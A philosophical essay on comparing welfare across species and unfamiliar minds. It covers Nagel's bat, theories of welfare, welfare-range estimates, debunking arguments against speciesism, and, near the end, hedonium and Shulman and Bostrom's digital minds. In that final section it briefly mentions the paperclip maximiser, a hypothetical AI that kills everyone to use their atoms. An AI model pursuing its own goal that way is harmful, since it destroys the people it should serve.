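Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is the best-known account of what we can't know about other minds. A creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel assumes that bats, as mammals, are conscious. But they find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes, and there is no reason to think that this feels like anything a human can imagine.

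A person trying to imagine being a bat might picture herself with webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel says this tells her only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Her imagination can draw only on her own experience, and she can't get to the bat's by adding to hers or taking parts away.

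Nagel argues that bats' bodies and behaviour let us believe they feel some kind of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but that we can't conceive the specific way these feel to them. He also allows that understanding comes in degrees. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine very roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

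The objection from ignorance could use Nagel's argument like this:

1. We can know whether an experience is good for someone only if we know what it is like.
2. No human can know what the experiences of Strange are like.
3. Therefore, no human can know whether those experiences are good for the beings who have them.

The bat itself is a counterexample to the first premise, because we can sometimes tell whether an experience is good or bad without knowing what it is like. If a bat has torn its wing and shrieks whenever anything touches it, we can be fairly sure that its experience is bad, although we don't know exactly how it feels. A woman born without a sense of smell can tell that other people enjoy the smell of bread, because she sees them close their eyes and walk towards the bakery.

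But the evidence in these cases depends on similarities to us. Bats have nerves like ours and pull away from things that injure them. Nagel thinks that if there is conscious life elsewhere in the universe, we probably couldn't describe some of it even in our most general terms for experience. If that is true of Strange, words like "pain" and "enjoyment" may not apply to its beings, and the conclusion could be true of them even though the first premise is false.

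It is also harder to know how good an experience is than whether it is good. We may know that a bat enjoys catching a moth, but not whether it enjoys this more than a child enjoys an ice cream. To choose between Garden at 50 and Strange at 60, we need to know how good the experiences are.

Being unable to imagine an experience doesn't show that there is little to it, though some people take it that way. Nagel imagines intelligent bats or Martians studying humans. They might be unable to conceive of our experience and decide that only a few general states, such as perception and appetite, apply to us. We know they would be wrong, because we know how much more there is to our experience.

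### What would make a life in Strange go well

Suppose the beings of Strange spend most of their time thrumming, an activity that no human can follow. Whether thrumming makes their lives better depends partly on what makes any life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

Hedonists think only pleasure is good for anyone and only displeasure is bad. Bob Fischer, a philosopher who compares the welfare of different species, adds that on this view the source of an experience doesn't matter. Thrumming is therefore good for the beings of Strange if it feels good to them, and an unfamiliar pleasure counts as much as a familiar one. This theory supports the music teacher only if singing feels better than thrumming.

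On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This makes Strange easier to study from outside. If its beings will cross a desert and miss several meals to thrum, we can tell that they badly want to thrum without knowing what thrumming is like. We can also rank their desires by watching which things they give up for others. But we still can't tell whether the strongest desire in Strange is stronger than a human's wish to see her children again, because nobody in either world has to choose between the two.

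According to objective list theories, several things are good for people, typically including friendship, knowledge and achievement. Fischer takes these lists to include pleasure, along with other things that are good for us whether or not we enjoy them. The beings of Strange may have no friends, which would count against their lives. But humans wrote all the lists we have and would never have thought of including thrumming, so its absence is poor evidence that it isn't good.

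Perhaps a life goes well when a creature flourishes as a member of its kind. Aristotle's proper pleasures fit this view, as does Korsgaard's claim that a pig loses nothing by missing Chopin. Thrumming would be good for the beings of Strange if doing it well is part of flourishing for their kind. This theory allows that unfamiliar lives can be good, but it makes them hard to compare with ours. A thriving oyster may be flourishing more than Haydn was when he had a headache, but few people would infer that the oyster was better off.

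Different theories of welfare might also be true of different species. This may seem likely because humans, oysters and the beings of Strange have so little in common. The philosopher Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) rejects this and defends the view that the same theory is true of every being that has welfare. The opposite view is called variabilism.

Invariabilism allows different things to be good for different creatures. If hedonism is true of all creatures, Chopin is still good for Hugh and mud for Pete. But invariabilism also lets us test a theory about human adults by applying it to other creatures. Lin does this with newborn babies in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*. Some theories require mental abilities that babies lack, while hedonism requires only the capacity for pleasure. Lin argues that the more demanding theories are false of babies, and so are probably false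 of us.

Variabilism also has an odd implication if welfare in simple animals consists only of happiness, and welfare in humans consists of something more sophisticated. At some point in evolution, one of our ancestors presumably had a child to whom a different theory of welfare applied. A variabilist could answer that the change was gradual, with the new ingredient counting for very little at first. That makes the view less odd but more complicated, and invariabilism is still simpler.

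If invariabilism is true, the music teacher could say that music is a basic part of welfare for everyone, but then every bat and oyster is worse off for never having sung. He could instead say that music is good for humans because it gives them something more general, such as pleasure or achievement. That is easier to believe, but thrumming might provide the same thing. Agar's claim that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it raises a similar question about what valuable human experiences have in common that makes them good for humans.

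A variabilist avoids this choice, because she can put music on the list for humans alone. But then she can't count Strange as worse off for lacking music.

### Minds that feel neither pleasure nor pain

The beings of Strange might also be conscious but have no capacity for pleasure, suffering or emotion. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such creatures Vulcans, though Spock in *Star Trek* has some feelings. They still see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and concludes that every conscious being has moral status.

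Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, shares Chalmers's reaction but rejects his conclusion, because it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour, and neither has any welfare. Smithies therefore replaces the Vulcan with the Blob, a creature that drifts along the bottom of the sea, seeing red things and thinking "that is red". The Blob doesn't care whether it sees red things or whether it goes on existing, and it is hard to think of anything we could do that would be good or bad for it.

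Smithies explains this with what philosophers call the resonance constraint. The idea is that something can be good for a person only if it connects in some way with what she would find attractive. His argument, slightly simplified, is:

1. A being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it good reasons to act.
2. Such attitudes give a being good reasons to act only by disposing it to feel pleasure in what they are about.
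3. Therefore, a being that can't feel pleasure has no welfare.

The second premise rules out Vulcans as well as Blobs. Smithies supports it with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he gets no pleasure from turning radios on or from the thought of it. Smithies thinks this man has no reason to turn on radios and doesn't really desire to, because he only has a tendency to do it.

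Smithies, like Butler, thinks that a person can take pleasure in something without making the pleasure her aim, so he isn't saying that everyone acts for the sake of pleasure.

The case of the Blob is convincing, but the radio example leaves room for doubt about Vulcans. Turning on radios may seem pointless because the man feels no pleasure, or because he can't see anything worthwhile in doing it. Quinn himself held that the man lacked the thought that his behaviour led to something good. A Vulcan who has spent forty years on a proof could have that thought. If someone burned her notes, that would seem bad for her and not just for mathematics. Smithies replies that a belief about value can't create a reason, only pass on the reasons that support it. He also points out that animals and small children act on their desires without beliefs about value. This second point is a good objection to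 requiring such beliefs, but it doesn't show that they could never be enough.

If Smithies is right, a world of Vulcans would contain no welfare, however interesting its inhabitants' thoughts were. It might still be valuable in another way, because he thinks a conscious world is better, other things being equal, than an unconscious one, just as a planet with plants seems better than bare rock. So a chooser who is impressed by reports of vast and intricate minds in Strange should also ask whether anything matters to those minds.

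### How researchers compare species

Some people have to compare welfare across species for practical reasons, such as deciding whether a charity's help would benefit chickens or pigs more. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists traits that might affect an animal's moral status or how well or badly its life can go, such as long-term planning, sociability and the complexity of its feelings. It warns that people often treat all fish or all insects as alike in these respects, although both groups are extremely diverse.

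Its later work on moral weights estimates an animal's *welfare range*, which is the distance between the best and the worst states that the animal can be in, compared with the same distance for a human. The researchers mostly assumed hedonism, so they were comparing how intense good and bad feelings can be. In outline, the method was:

1. Choose dozens of traits that might indicate intense feelings.
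2. Search the scientific literature for evidence that each species has them.
3. Convert the results into a welfare range, using several models that weigh the traits differently.
4. Reduce the figure to allow for the chance that the animal isn't conscious at all.

The researchers estimated values for eleven farmed species on a scale where a human is 1. Their middle estimates were about 0.5 for pigs and about 0.33 for chickens. If the chicken figure is right, relieving three chickens of the worst suffering they can feel does as much good as doing so for one human. The researchers were very unsure of these estimates, and their plausible values for chickens ran from almost zero to nearly 0.9. Fischer thinks the best single indicator might be something like the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, but he calls it imperfect.

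Using these figures isn't speciesist in itself, because they are estimates of how much is at stake for each animal. A person would be speciesist if she reduced the chicken's figure further because it is a chicken.

*Welfare comparisons within and across species* points out that the data in any such comparison fit more than one conclusion. Suppose one hen has twice as much stress hormone in her blood as another. She may be suffering more, or her body may produce more of the hormone for the same amount of suffering. To decide, we have to assume that the hens are similar in certain ways. That assumption is reasonable for two hens of the same breed, weaker for a hen and a salmon, and very speculative for a hen and a being from Strange. Choosing the traits involves the same difficulty, because researchers look for traits that seem to go with intense feeling in humans and similar animals.

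Tatjana Višak rejects the more basic assumption that creatures with greater cognitive capacities can also be better off, which most philosophers who have written about this accept. Višak argues that all species have the same capacity for welfare, whatever their cognitive capacities. On this view, a hen with the best life a hen can have may be as well off as any human. The view would also make Strange at 500 impossible if no human life could reach 500.

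It is hard to believe that the capacity for welfare never varies, though. The Blob can't be well or badly off at all. If we gave it a faint capacity for enjoyment, then strengthened it slightly, it would be surprising if the Blob could suddenly feel everything a human can. Višak's view is still a useful warning against assuming that a cleverer animal must feel more. A dog who doesn't understand why the vet is hurting her, or that it will soon be over, may suffer more than a human patient would.

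### Two reasons to discount

Nobody has a list of traits for Strange, so anyone choosing between the worlds has to work with probabilities. Suppose she thinks a life there is worth 60 if its experience is good for the being who has it, and nothing if it isn't, perhaps because the beings are like the Blob. If *p* is the chance that the experience is good, the expected welfare of each life (the average of the possible values, weighted by their chances) is 60*p*. If a life with good experience might instead be worth 500, the expected welfare is 500*p*.

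If a life in Garden is worth 50 and a life in Strange would be worth 60, Garden has the higher expected welfare per life when 60*p* is less than 50, so *p* must be below 0.83. If a life in Strange would be worth 500, *p* must be below 0.1. A moderate doubt is enough in the first case, since a one in four chance that the experience is worthless lowers the expected welfare of a life in Strange to 45. In the second case, she would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the experience was worthless.

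These thresholds assume that the experience can't be bad. Suppose a life in Strange has a welfare of −60 if it isn't good. The expected welfare is then 60*p* − 60(1 − *p*), and Garden is better whenever *p* is below about 0.92. If the two values are 500 and −500, Garden is better whenever *p* is below 0.55. Someone who seriously fears that the beings of Strange are miserable therefore has a much stronger case for choosing Garden than someone who only suspects that they feel nothing.

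Discounting for uncertainty can look like favouring humans. Multiplying the welfare of Strange by *p* affects the choice in the same way as giving human welfare a weight *w* of 1/*p*, so a *p* of 0.83 corresponds to the earlier threshold of 1.2, and a *p* of 0.1 to the threshold of 10. We can't tell which discount a person is using just from her choice of Garden, but we can tell from how she responds to evidence about the welfare of Strange.

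Suppose a woman sets *p* at 0.5, so a life in Strange with a welfare of 60 if the experience is good has an expected welfare of only 30. Researchers then carry out the exchange of minds, and nearly everyone in both groups prefers life with the minds of Strange. If this result is nine times as likely when the experience is good as when it is worthless, her odds that it is good rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and *p* becomes 0.9. The expected welfare rises to 54, and she should now choose Strange.

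Her neighbour has never doubted that life in Strange is worth 60, but he gives human welfare a weight of 1.3, so Garden counts as 65 for him. The experiment makes no difference to him because it could only show that the experience in Strange is good, which he already believed. He discounts that experience because of whose it is. A moral argument might persuade him to give human welfare less weight.

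Evidence can increase the discount for uncertainty as well as reduce it. If the volunteers had come back horrified, the woman would have been right to lower *p*. Either way, her discount depends on what she learns, and it would disappear if she became certain that the experience was good.

Some people who claim to be uncertain may be doing what her neighbour does. A man might say that *p* is 0.05 and keep it there whatever anyone reports, always finding a new reason to distrust the witnesses. He resembles the man who dropped each standard for favouring humans as soon as someone else met it. But a person whose *p* never moves isn't always prejudiced. If Strange is as alien as Nagel thinks some minds may be, there might be no evidence that bears on the question. An honest doubter should still be able to describe what evidence would change her mind, even if nobody could obtain it.

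The beings of Strange can make the same calculation about us. They know their own experience firsthand, but may wonder whether music is worth anything to the creatures who make it. Each side could then prefer its own world without partiality, because it knows that world better. Unlike a disagreement between two loyal groups, this one would end if both sides learned enough about each other.

Uncertainty is also not always a reason to discount. If a life in Strange is equally likely to be worth 20 or 100, its expected welfare is still 60. If someone has already allowed for the chance of disappointment to reach 60, multiplying by *p* counts the same doubt twice. Not knowing what Strange is like is a reason to rate it below 60 only if the experience is more likely to fall short of that figure than to exceed it, or would fall short by more.

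The ninety-year-old with the deciding vote could examine her motives by imagining that she can leave the decision to someone who shares her values and will vote in two hundred years' time, after a long study of minds like those of Strange. Neither world will begin for another three hundred years. She should be glad to wait if she prefers Garden because she is uncertain about Strange. But if she prefers Garden because its people are human, no finding from the study would change her vote.

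## Where the preference comes from, and whether its origin discredits it

The neighbour who gives human welfare a weight of 1.3 would not change his mind because of any discovery about Strange, but a critic could try explaining where his preference came from. If he learned that he puts humans first because he has always eaten pork, or because his ancestors distrusted other tribes, he might wonder whether he has any good reason to.

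A critic who argues like this needs evidence of where the preference comes from and a reason to distrust that source. Psychologists can help with the evidence, although they came to the subject late. Caviola, in *The Psychology of Speciesism*, searched psychology journals and found fewer than 30 publications on speciesism in 70 years, compared with almost 3,000 on racism.

### Who favours humans, and how much

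*The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2018) presents a questionnaire that measures how far people assign moral worth by species. In five studies with students and online volunteers, scores varied widely between people but changed little when the same people took the test again. People with higher scores tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, to believe that stronger groups may dominate weaker ones, and to show less empathy and less open-minded thinking. Their scores also predicted choices such as giving to a charity for dogs rather than one for pigs, or taking a meat snack over a vegetarian one.

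These findings support Singer's comparison with racism as a claim about psychology, but they are much weaker evidence that favouring humans is wrong. If people who distrusted foreigners also tended to be unusually strict about burglary, that would not make burglary more acceptable. Caviola calls the research purely descriptive, though he thinks the link with racism might make us question speciesism.

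Humans' greater intelligence and capacity to suffer explain only part of why people favour them, although people often give these as their reasons. Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather help a chimpanzee or a human with a severe mental disability. Participants were much more willing to help the human, even when they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most put humans first even when told that the animals had equal or greater mental capacities, though participants also gave more weight to individuals with greater capacities.

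Someone who saves the human may believe humans matter more, or may be loyal to her own kind. *Humans first* reports that many participants thought *every* individual should put its own species first, which would allow a Martian to save Martians. Others thought humans had greater value in an absolute sense. An argument against one of these views may not affect the other.

Children seem to favour humans less than adults do. In 2021 the psychologist Matti Wilks, Caviola and other colleagues reported two studies with 622 participants. Adults and children aged five to nine had to decide whom to save when different numbers of humans and animals were in danger. Almost all the adults chose to save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human.

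If a dog had as much to lose as a person, an adult who left a hundred dogs to die to save one person would be using a weight *w* of at least 100, but many adults presumably think a dog has less to lose. Children may not understand how much a person loses by dying, so being less influenced by society doesn't necessarily make their judgment better. Still, the study suggests that people learn much of the adult preference as they grow up.

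The preference appears in many countries. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022) cites the project's finding that people would rather the car killed a cat or a dog than a human. The preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included many in Latin America. The visitors were not a representative sample of any country, but it would be surprising if self-selection alone produced such a large pattern.

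Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, suggests that speciesist intuitions would look less reliable if they were hasty and people lost them after sustained reflection. But Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people put humans first more when asked to deliberate than when asked to think emotionally. This isn't conclusive, because deliberating during a survey is not sustained reflection, and people can use the time to think of excuses for their preference.

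Hopster gives other reasons for caution. Many surveys force people to choose between two answers, and so record their first reaction. Most respondents have never thought about the principles involved, so they may change their views while filling in the questionnaire. And even if a survey found that everyone was a speciesist, speciesism could still be wrong.

### How a debunking argument works

Suppose Pam comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. Then she remembers that she has eaten mushrooms known for causing hallucinations of marsupials. There could still be a kangaroo in her kitchen, but she no longer has any reason to think so. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, uses her to explain debunking arguments, which try to show that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Against the belief that humans matter more, such an argument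 could go:

1. People have the intuition that humans matter more than other animals because of group bias, or because they want to excuse eating meat.
2. Neither source tracks moral truth. Each would produce the intuition whether or not humans really mattered more.
3. An intuition that comes from such a source is no evidence for what it tells us.
4. Therefore, the intuition that humans matter more is no evidence that they do.

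The argument does not disprove the belief that humans matter more, and someone could find other evidence for it. But defenders of speciesism often rely on intuition to support it. Jaquet thinks that once we discount that intuition, we should accept the opposite one, that merely biological differences don't matter, because nothing is left to count against it.

### Group bias

Jaquet uses "tribalism" to mean the tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders. We notice which groups matter around us and sort individuals by signs such as language or skin colour. Then we treat our own group better and come to believe that it deserves better treatment.

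The groups can be trivial. The psychologists Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided people into two groups, told them the split was random, and let them hand out money. Participants would accept less money for their own group if this kept the other group further behind. Someone who chose Garden alone at 50 over having both Garden and Strange at 45 might be doing something similar.

Jaquet thinks that the distinction between humans and animals works like any other distinction between groups. In one study he cites, Tendayi Viki and colleagues gave British participants English and French names to match with words such as "pet", "wild", "person" and "citizen". They matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones. Other researchers have found that people feel more for abused animals that are more closely related to us.

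He gives two reasons for distrusting tribalism. It evolved because it helped our ancestors cooperate within their tribes, and it would have helped them whether or not outsiders mattered less. It also seems to have led to a great deal of racism.

The evidence about causes is the weaker part of this argument. Viki's experiment shows that British people associate foreigners with animals, but not that they discount a pig's interests *because* it is an outsider. The study of children is also a problem for Jaquet. He says that infants already prefer their own group and that young children in many cultures distinguish sharply between humans and animals. If an evolved group bias explained the preference for humans, we would expect that preference to be strong by the age of five, yet most of the children would save the ten pigs. He could plausibly answer that they haven't yet learned which groups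 are supposed to count, but that makes upbringing a larger part of the explanation.

The argument from tribalism's record is better. A defender of speciesism may object that group loyalty also leads people to believe, correctly, that they owe more to their own children. Jaquet replies that this belief comes from separate mechanisms, which evolved to make us care for relatives and friends, and that it may be unjustified too. The defender could also say that a bias might mislead us about race but not about species. But if a thermometer read ten degrees too high in every room where we had checked it, we would be unwise to trust it in the kitchen just because we hadn't checked it there. If the preference does come from group bias, that bias's record on race is a good reason to be suspicious of the preference.

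### Eating meat with a clear conscience

Jaquet's *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* attributes speciesism to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most meat eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. They could relieve this discomfort by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that animals don't matter much.

He and Florian Cova tested this in three online experiments. They asked people how often they ate meat, then gave them a text to read. In one experiment, some participants read an ethical argument for vegetarianism, while others read only about its health benefits. Everyone then rated nine statements, such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In all three experiments, the meat eaters whose text reminded them of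 the ethical problem gave more speciesist answers than the others.

In *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, Hill and Bertrand (2020) report average scores of 3.8 to 4.2 for meat eaters who had read about the ethical problem, 3.6 to 3.8 for other meat eaters, and around 2 for the 81 vegetarians. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so even the meat eaters agreed only slightly on average, perhaps because several of the statements were so sweeping.

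Hill and Bertrand think that dissonance may merely strengthen a belief people already hold. They imagine a similar experiment in the United States before the Civil War, in which slave owners agree more strongly with racist statements after reading a moral argument against slavery. We would not conclude that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, because people who owned none were racist too. Similarly, a vegetarian may deny that human interests should *always* come first but think they sometimes should, and people who would never eat a dog still rank dogs below humans. Hill and Bertrand conclude that the belief has some other source as well, and that the experiments give us no reason to think that source unreliable.

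Jaquet replies that meat eaters feel some dissonance all the time, including those who had read only about health. He also points out that the more meat people ate, the more speciesist their answers were. But the correlation among about 1,500 meat eaters was 0.17, so differences in meat eating accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers.

Jaquet cites better evidence from a study by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan. Participants gave tapirs a higher moral standing after learning that tapirs were intelligent, but learning the same about pigs didn't change their judgment of pigs. People seem to bend their standards for animals they eat. This explains why pigs rank below tapirs better than it explains why both rank below humans. It also has little bearing on the choice between Garden and Strange, because nobody eats the beings of Strange. A critic of someone who chooses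 Garden would do better to rely on group bias.

Either bias can weaken the belief even if it explains only part of it. In his paper on tribalism, Jaquet suggests that we subtract whatever part of our confidence comes from unreliable sources. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that human welfare deserves a weight of 1.3, and gives the other 20 per cent to a weight of 1. If she averages the two weights by her confidence in each, she gets 1.24 and prefers Garden to Strange at 60. If she then decides that half her confidence in the higher weight came from group bias, that confidence falls to 40 per cent, the average falls to 1.12, and she should prefer Strange.

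Nobody knows how to measure how much of a person's confidence comes from bias. If two biases overlap, correcting for both may count the same distortion twice.

### Hopster's distinction

Hopster thinks debunking arguments are promising, and that speciesist intuitions are a good target because they benefit the people who have them. But he objects that the paper on meat eating targets the wrong belief. On its definition, anyone who thinks humans differ from other animals in some morally relevant way holds the speciesist belief. That would include Singer, who thinks death is usually a greater loss for a human.

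Hopster therefore separates speciesism from species-relativism. A speciesist favours humans even when other animals have similar interests, whereas a species-relativist thinks that species differ in morally relevant ways, so their interests are often not alike. For example, green sea turtles don't look after their young and probably never feel regret, while a human parent may suffer terribly when a child dies. Someone who would do more to prevent the parent's loss than the turtle's need not be favouring humans, because she may think the parent would suffer much more. Jaquet's later paper mostly avoids the objection, because it targets the belief that humans *matter more*.

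Researchers can easily confuse the two views in surveys. A species-relativist who thinks human interests are usually greater might agree that they should come first in a conflict, and a researcher would then count her as a speciesist. *Humans first* adds to the confusion by using "species-relativism" to mean indexical speciesism, the view that members of every species should put their own species first.

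The debunking argument affects these views differently:

- **Humans matter more, even when interests are alike.** Someone who believes this only because it seems obvious has lost her evidence if the feeling comes from group bias.
- **Every species should put its own first.** Jaquet says that this principle isn't especially intuitive, and that people accept it only because it supports their belief about humans. But many of the participants in *Humans first* accepted it, and group bias doesn't easily explain why a human would tell Martians to put Martians first. They may have said so only to be consistent.
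- **Humans often have more at stake.** Biologists can check what turtles feel, at least to some extent, so this belief need not rest on intuition. People's motives can still distort it. In one study, participants credited cows with fewer mental capacities after eating beef than after eating nuts.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Evolution presumably also explains why people think pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind being burned would be less likely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits a moral belief, it discredits this one too, and the critic could no longer object to the suffering in slaughterhouses. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all our values at once. The critic needs a local argument that discredits the preference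 for human and familiar goods but not the belief that pain is bad.

Jaquet replies that the evidence that tribalism evolved is much better than the evidence that our whole moral sense did. Moral thinking may just be one use of a general ability to reason. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that our ancestors evolved eyes because they needed to see things on Earth, but eyes also let us see the stars, which did nothing for our ancestors' survival. Similarly, intelligence may have evolved for other purposes and still let us discover moral truths.

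But a defender of speciesism can say that she discovered the greater importance of humans in the same way. To answer her, the critic has to show that bias produced this particular belief, and general remarks about evolution won't do that.

Direct experience also supports the belief that suffering is bad. A woman who burns her hand can feel that the pain is bad for her, without relying on a moral instinct. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but this gives her no reason to doubt that they do. It takes a further argument to show that other people's pain matters too, and another to show that it matters equally.

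Some philosophers think equal consideration is especially safe from debunking. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use evolution to undermine egoism but not universal benevolence. An animal that cared as much for strangers' offspring as for its own would probably leave fewer descendants, so natural selection seems unlikely to have produced a belief in impartial concern.

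This rules out one unreliable source, but there are others. People may believe in equal consideration because their schools taught them to, or because they want to look fair. Hill and Bertrand suggest that vegetarians who have made an effort for animals may exaggerate how much animals matter to feel more secure in their commitment. Guy Kahane, another philosopher who writes about debunking, says that anyone who uses such an argument should first check that a similar influence didn't produce her own view. The critic can't claim to have made that check without experiments on egalitarians like those done on meat eaters.

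Discrediting a belief also doesn't tell us what to believe instead. Dale and Saad observe that a debunking argument against beliefs that favour humans might leave us with no view about the comparative moral standing of humans and artificial minds. For animals, Jaquet replaces the discredited view by appealing to the intuition that merely biological differences don't matter, but that intuition doesn't cover the beings of Strange, whose minds also differ from ours. If the neighbour learned that his weight of 1.3 came entirely from group bias, he would have no reason to keep it. He might return to a weight of 1 for lack of a reason to choose any other figure, but the experiments would not have shown that 1 was correct.

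### Liking what one grew up with

The music teacher's love of singing has causes too. Evolution gave him ears that respond to voices, and his parents sang to him. But almost every preference comes from some mixture of evolution and upbringing, including a preference for Strange, and so do many beliefs that nobody doubts. Most people know that seven eights are fifty-six only because a teacher made them repeat it. To discredit the music teacher's preference, a critic has to show that its causes are unreliable.

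The origin of a preference sometimes discredits it. Psychologists have found that people often come to like a picture or a tune more just because they have seen or heard it several times. Disgust is suspect as well. Hopster cites the philosopher Daniel Kelly's argument that disgust evolved to protect us from bad food and parasites, and so is a poor guide in moral matters. Our horror at Williams's worm-faced visitors is therefore weak evidence that there is anything wrong with them, though it is a good reason not to want to live near them.

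The teacher's upbringing is reliable evidence for some conclusions but not for others. If he believes that singing is *better* than thrumming, the critic can point out that he would have believed this however good thrumming was, because he has never come across it, so his upbringing is no evidence for the comparison. But it is good evidence that singing is worth having, because it taught him to hear what is there, just as learning Russian lets someone enjoy Pushkin. He can keep that belief and give up the comparison, though he would then have no reason to think that singing is worse than thrumming either.

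He may never have made the comparison, and may simply love singing and want it to continue. Love isn't a belief, but its origin can still count against it. A man who met his wife because a train was late has no reason to love her less, since the delay only gave him the chance to get to know her. It would be different if he learned that somebody had given him a potion that would have made him love whoever walked in next.

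The critic may say that growing up with something works like the potion, and would have made the teacher love whatever was around him. If she is right, his preference is harder to defend, and he will find her objection as hard to answer as the reversal test is to pass. But familiarity doesn't seem to be that powerful, since many people grow up beside a motorway and hardly any of them hope there will still be traffic noise in three hundred years.

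## Choosing between a human future and a better one for other minds

Although nobody will ever have to choose between Garden and Strange, writers on artificial intelligence take a similar choice seriously. If engineers learn to build machines that can feel, humanity's descendants may decide how to use all the matter and energy they can reach. Someone who wants these resources to produce as much good experience as possible may conclude that human beings are a poor use of them.

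### The case for hedonium

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, discusses an extreme version of this idea. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, usually imagined as some kind of computer. It wouldn't cook or fall in love unless those happened to be the cheapest ways of producing pleasure. A utilitarian argument for replacing humanity with it could go:

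1. Pleasure is the only thing that is good for anyone, and pain is the only thing that is bad.
2. One future is better than another if it contains a greater total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it.
3. The matter and energy that sustain human beings would produce far more pleasure as hedonium.
4. We should bring about the best future we can, whatever we have to do to get it.
5. Therefore, if we could turn everything into hedonium, including ourselves, we should.

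Carlsmith thinks that utilitarianism does have this consequence, at least in theory and given enough power. He compares utilitarianism with the paperclip maximiser, an example used by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. This imaginary AI values only paperclips, and it kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use.

Critics reject different premises. The music teacher rejects the first because he thinks singing has value beyond the pleasure it gives. Korsgaard rejects the second because she doesn't think we can add up what is good for different creatures. Višak would reject the third if she thought hedonium had no greater capacity for welfare than a human, and other people doubt that a computer could feel anything. McMahan says that partiality can't excuse killing. Perhaps a larger total can't excuse it either, which would be a reason to reject the fourth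 premise.

Rejecting only the fourth premise protects people alive now, but anyone who accepts the other three would still have to draw the uncomfortable conclusion that humanity's survival is a terrible waste, and be pleased if everyone peacefully decided not to have children. Their objection to killing might also fail, because, as Carlsmith notes, the amount of hedonium could exceed any threshold at which they allowed exceptions.

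Rejecting total welfare as the measure does little to favor Garden. Someone who cares about average welfare would also replace Garden at 50 with Strange at 500. So would someone who gives extra weight to the worse off by counting the square root of each person's welfare, since a life at 500 would count as about 22 and a life at 50 as about 7.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

Hedonium is easy to dismiss because it seems to have no life beyond its pleasure. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) raises a harder problem about digital minds, which run on computers and might have friends, projects and knowledge. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed digital mind could be conscious.

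Shulman and Bostrom begin with the utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Derek Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but can easily imagine millions of times as many lives. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could surpass humans in both quality of life and number. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting welfare from resources a "super-beneficiary", which they prefer as a politer term than "utility monster".

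Digital minds might get much more welfare than humans from the same resources, for several reasons. They could be cheap to run, and engineers could copy them in moments, whereas a human takes nine months to produce a baby. They might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into a calendar year. If welfare is getting what one wants, engineers could give them desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

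A designed mind might also feel more intense pleasure than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom argue for this from evolution. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds may lose every chance it had of reproducing, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to make our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An engineer designing a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains. This is speculative, as they say, but it is a good reason not to assume that human happiness is close to the maximum.

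The argument from energy use doesn't depend on unfamiliar experience. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The energy that supports Garden's 10 billion people would then support 1,200 billion digital minds. If each had a welfare of 50, the same as a human, they would have 60,000 billion units in total, and a person would need a weight *w* above 120 to prefer Garden. The music teacher and the great-grandmother need not object to these minds, which could sing in choirs all day and might count as our descendants.

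*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One enormously happy mind might have a stronger claim to a resource than any human has. A trillion ordinary minds would outweigh us only collectively, since none of them would individually have a stronger claim than a human does. The distinction matters for Korsgaard because she can ignore the number of minds but still has to explain what we owe to a single mind that would lose a thousand times as much as we would.

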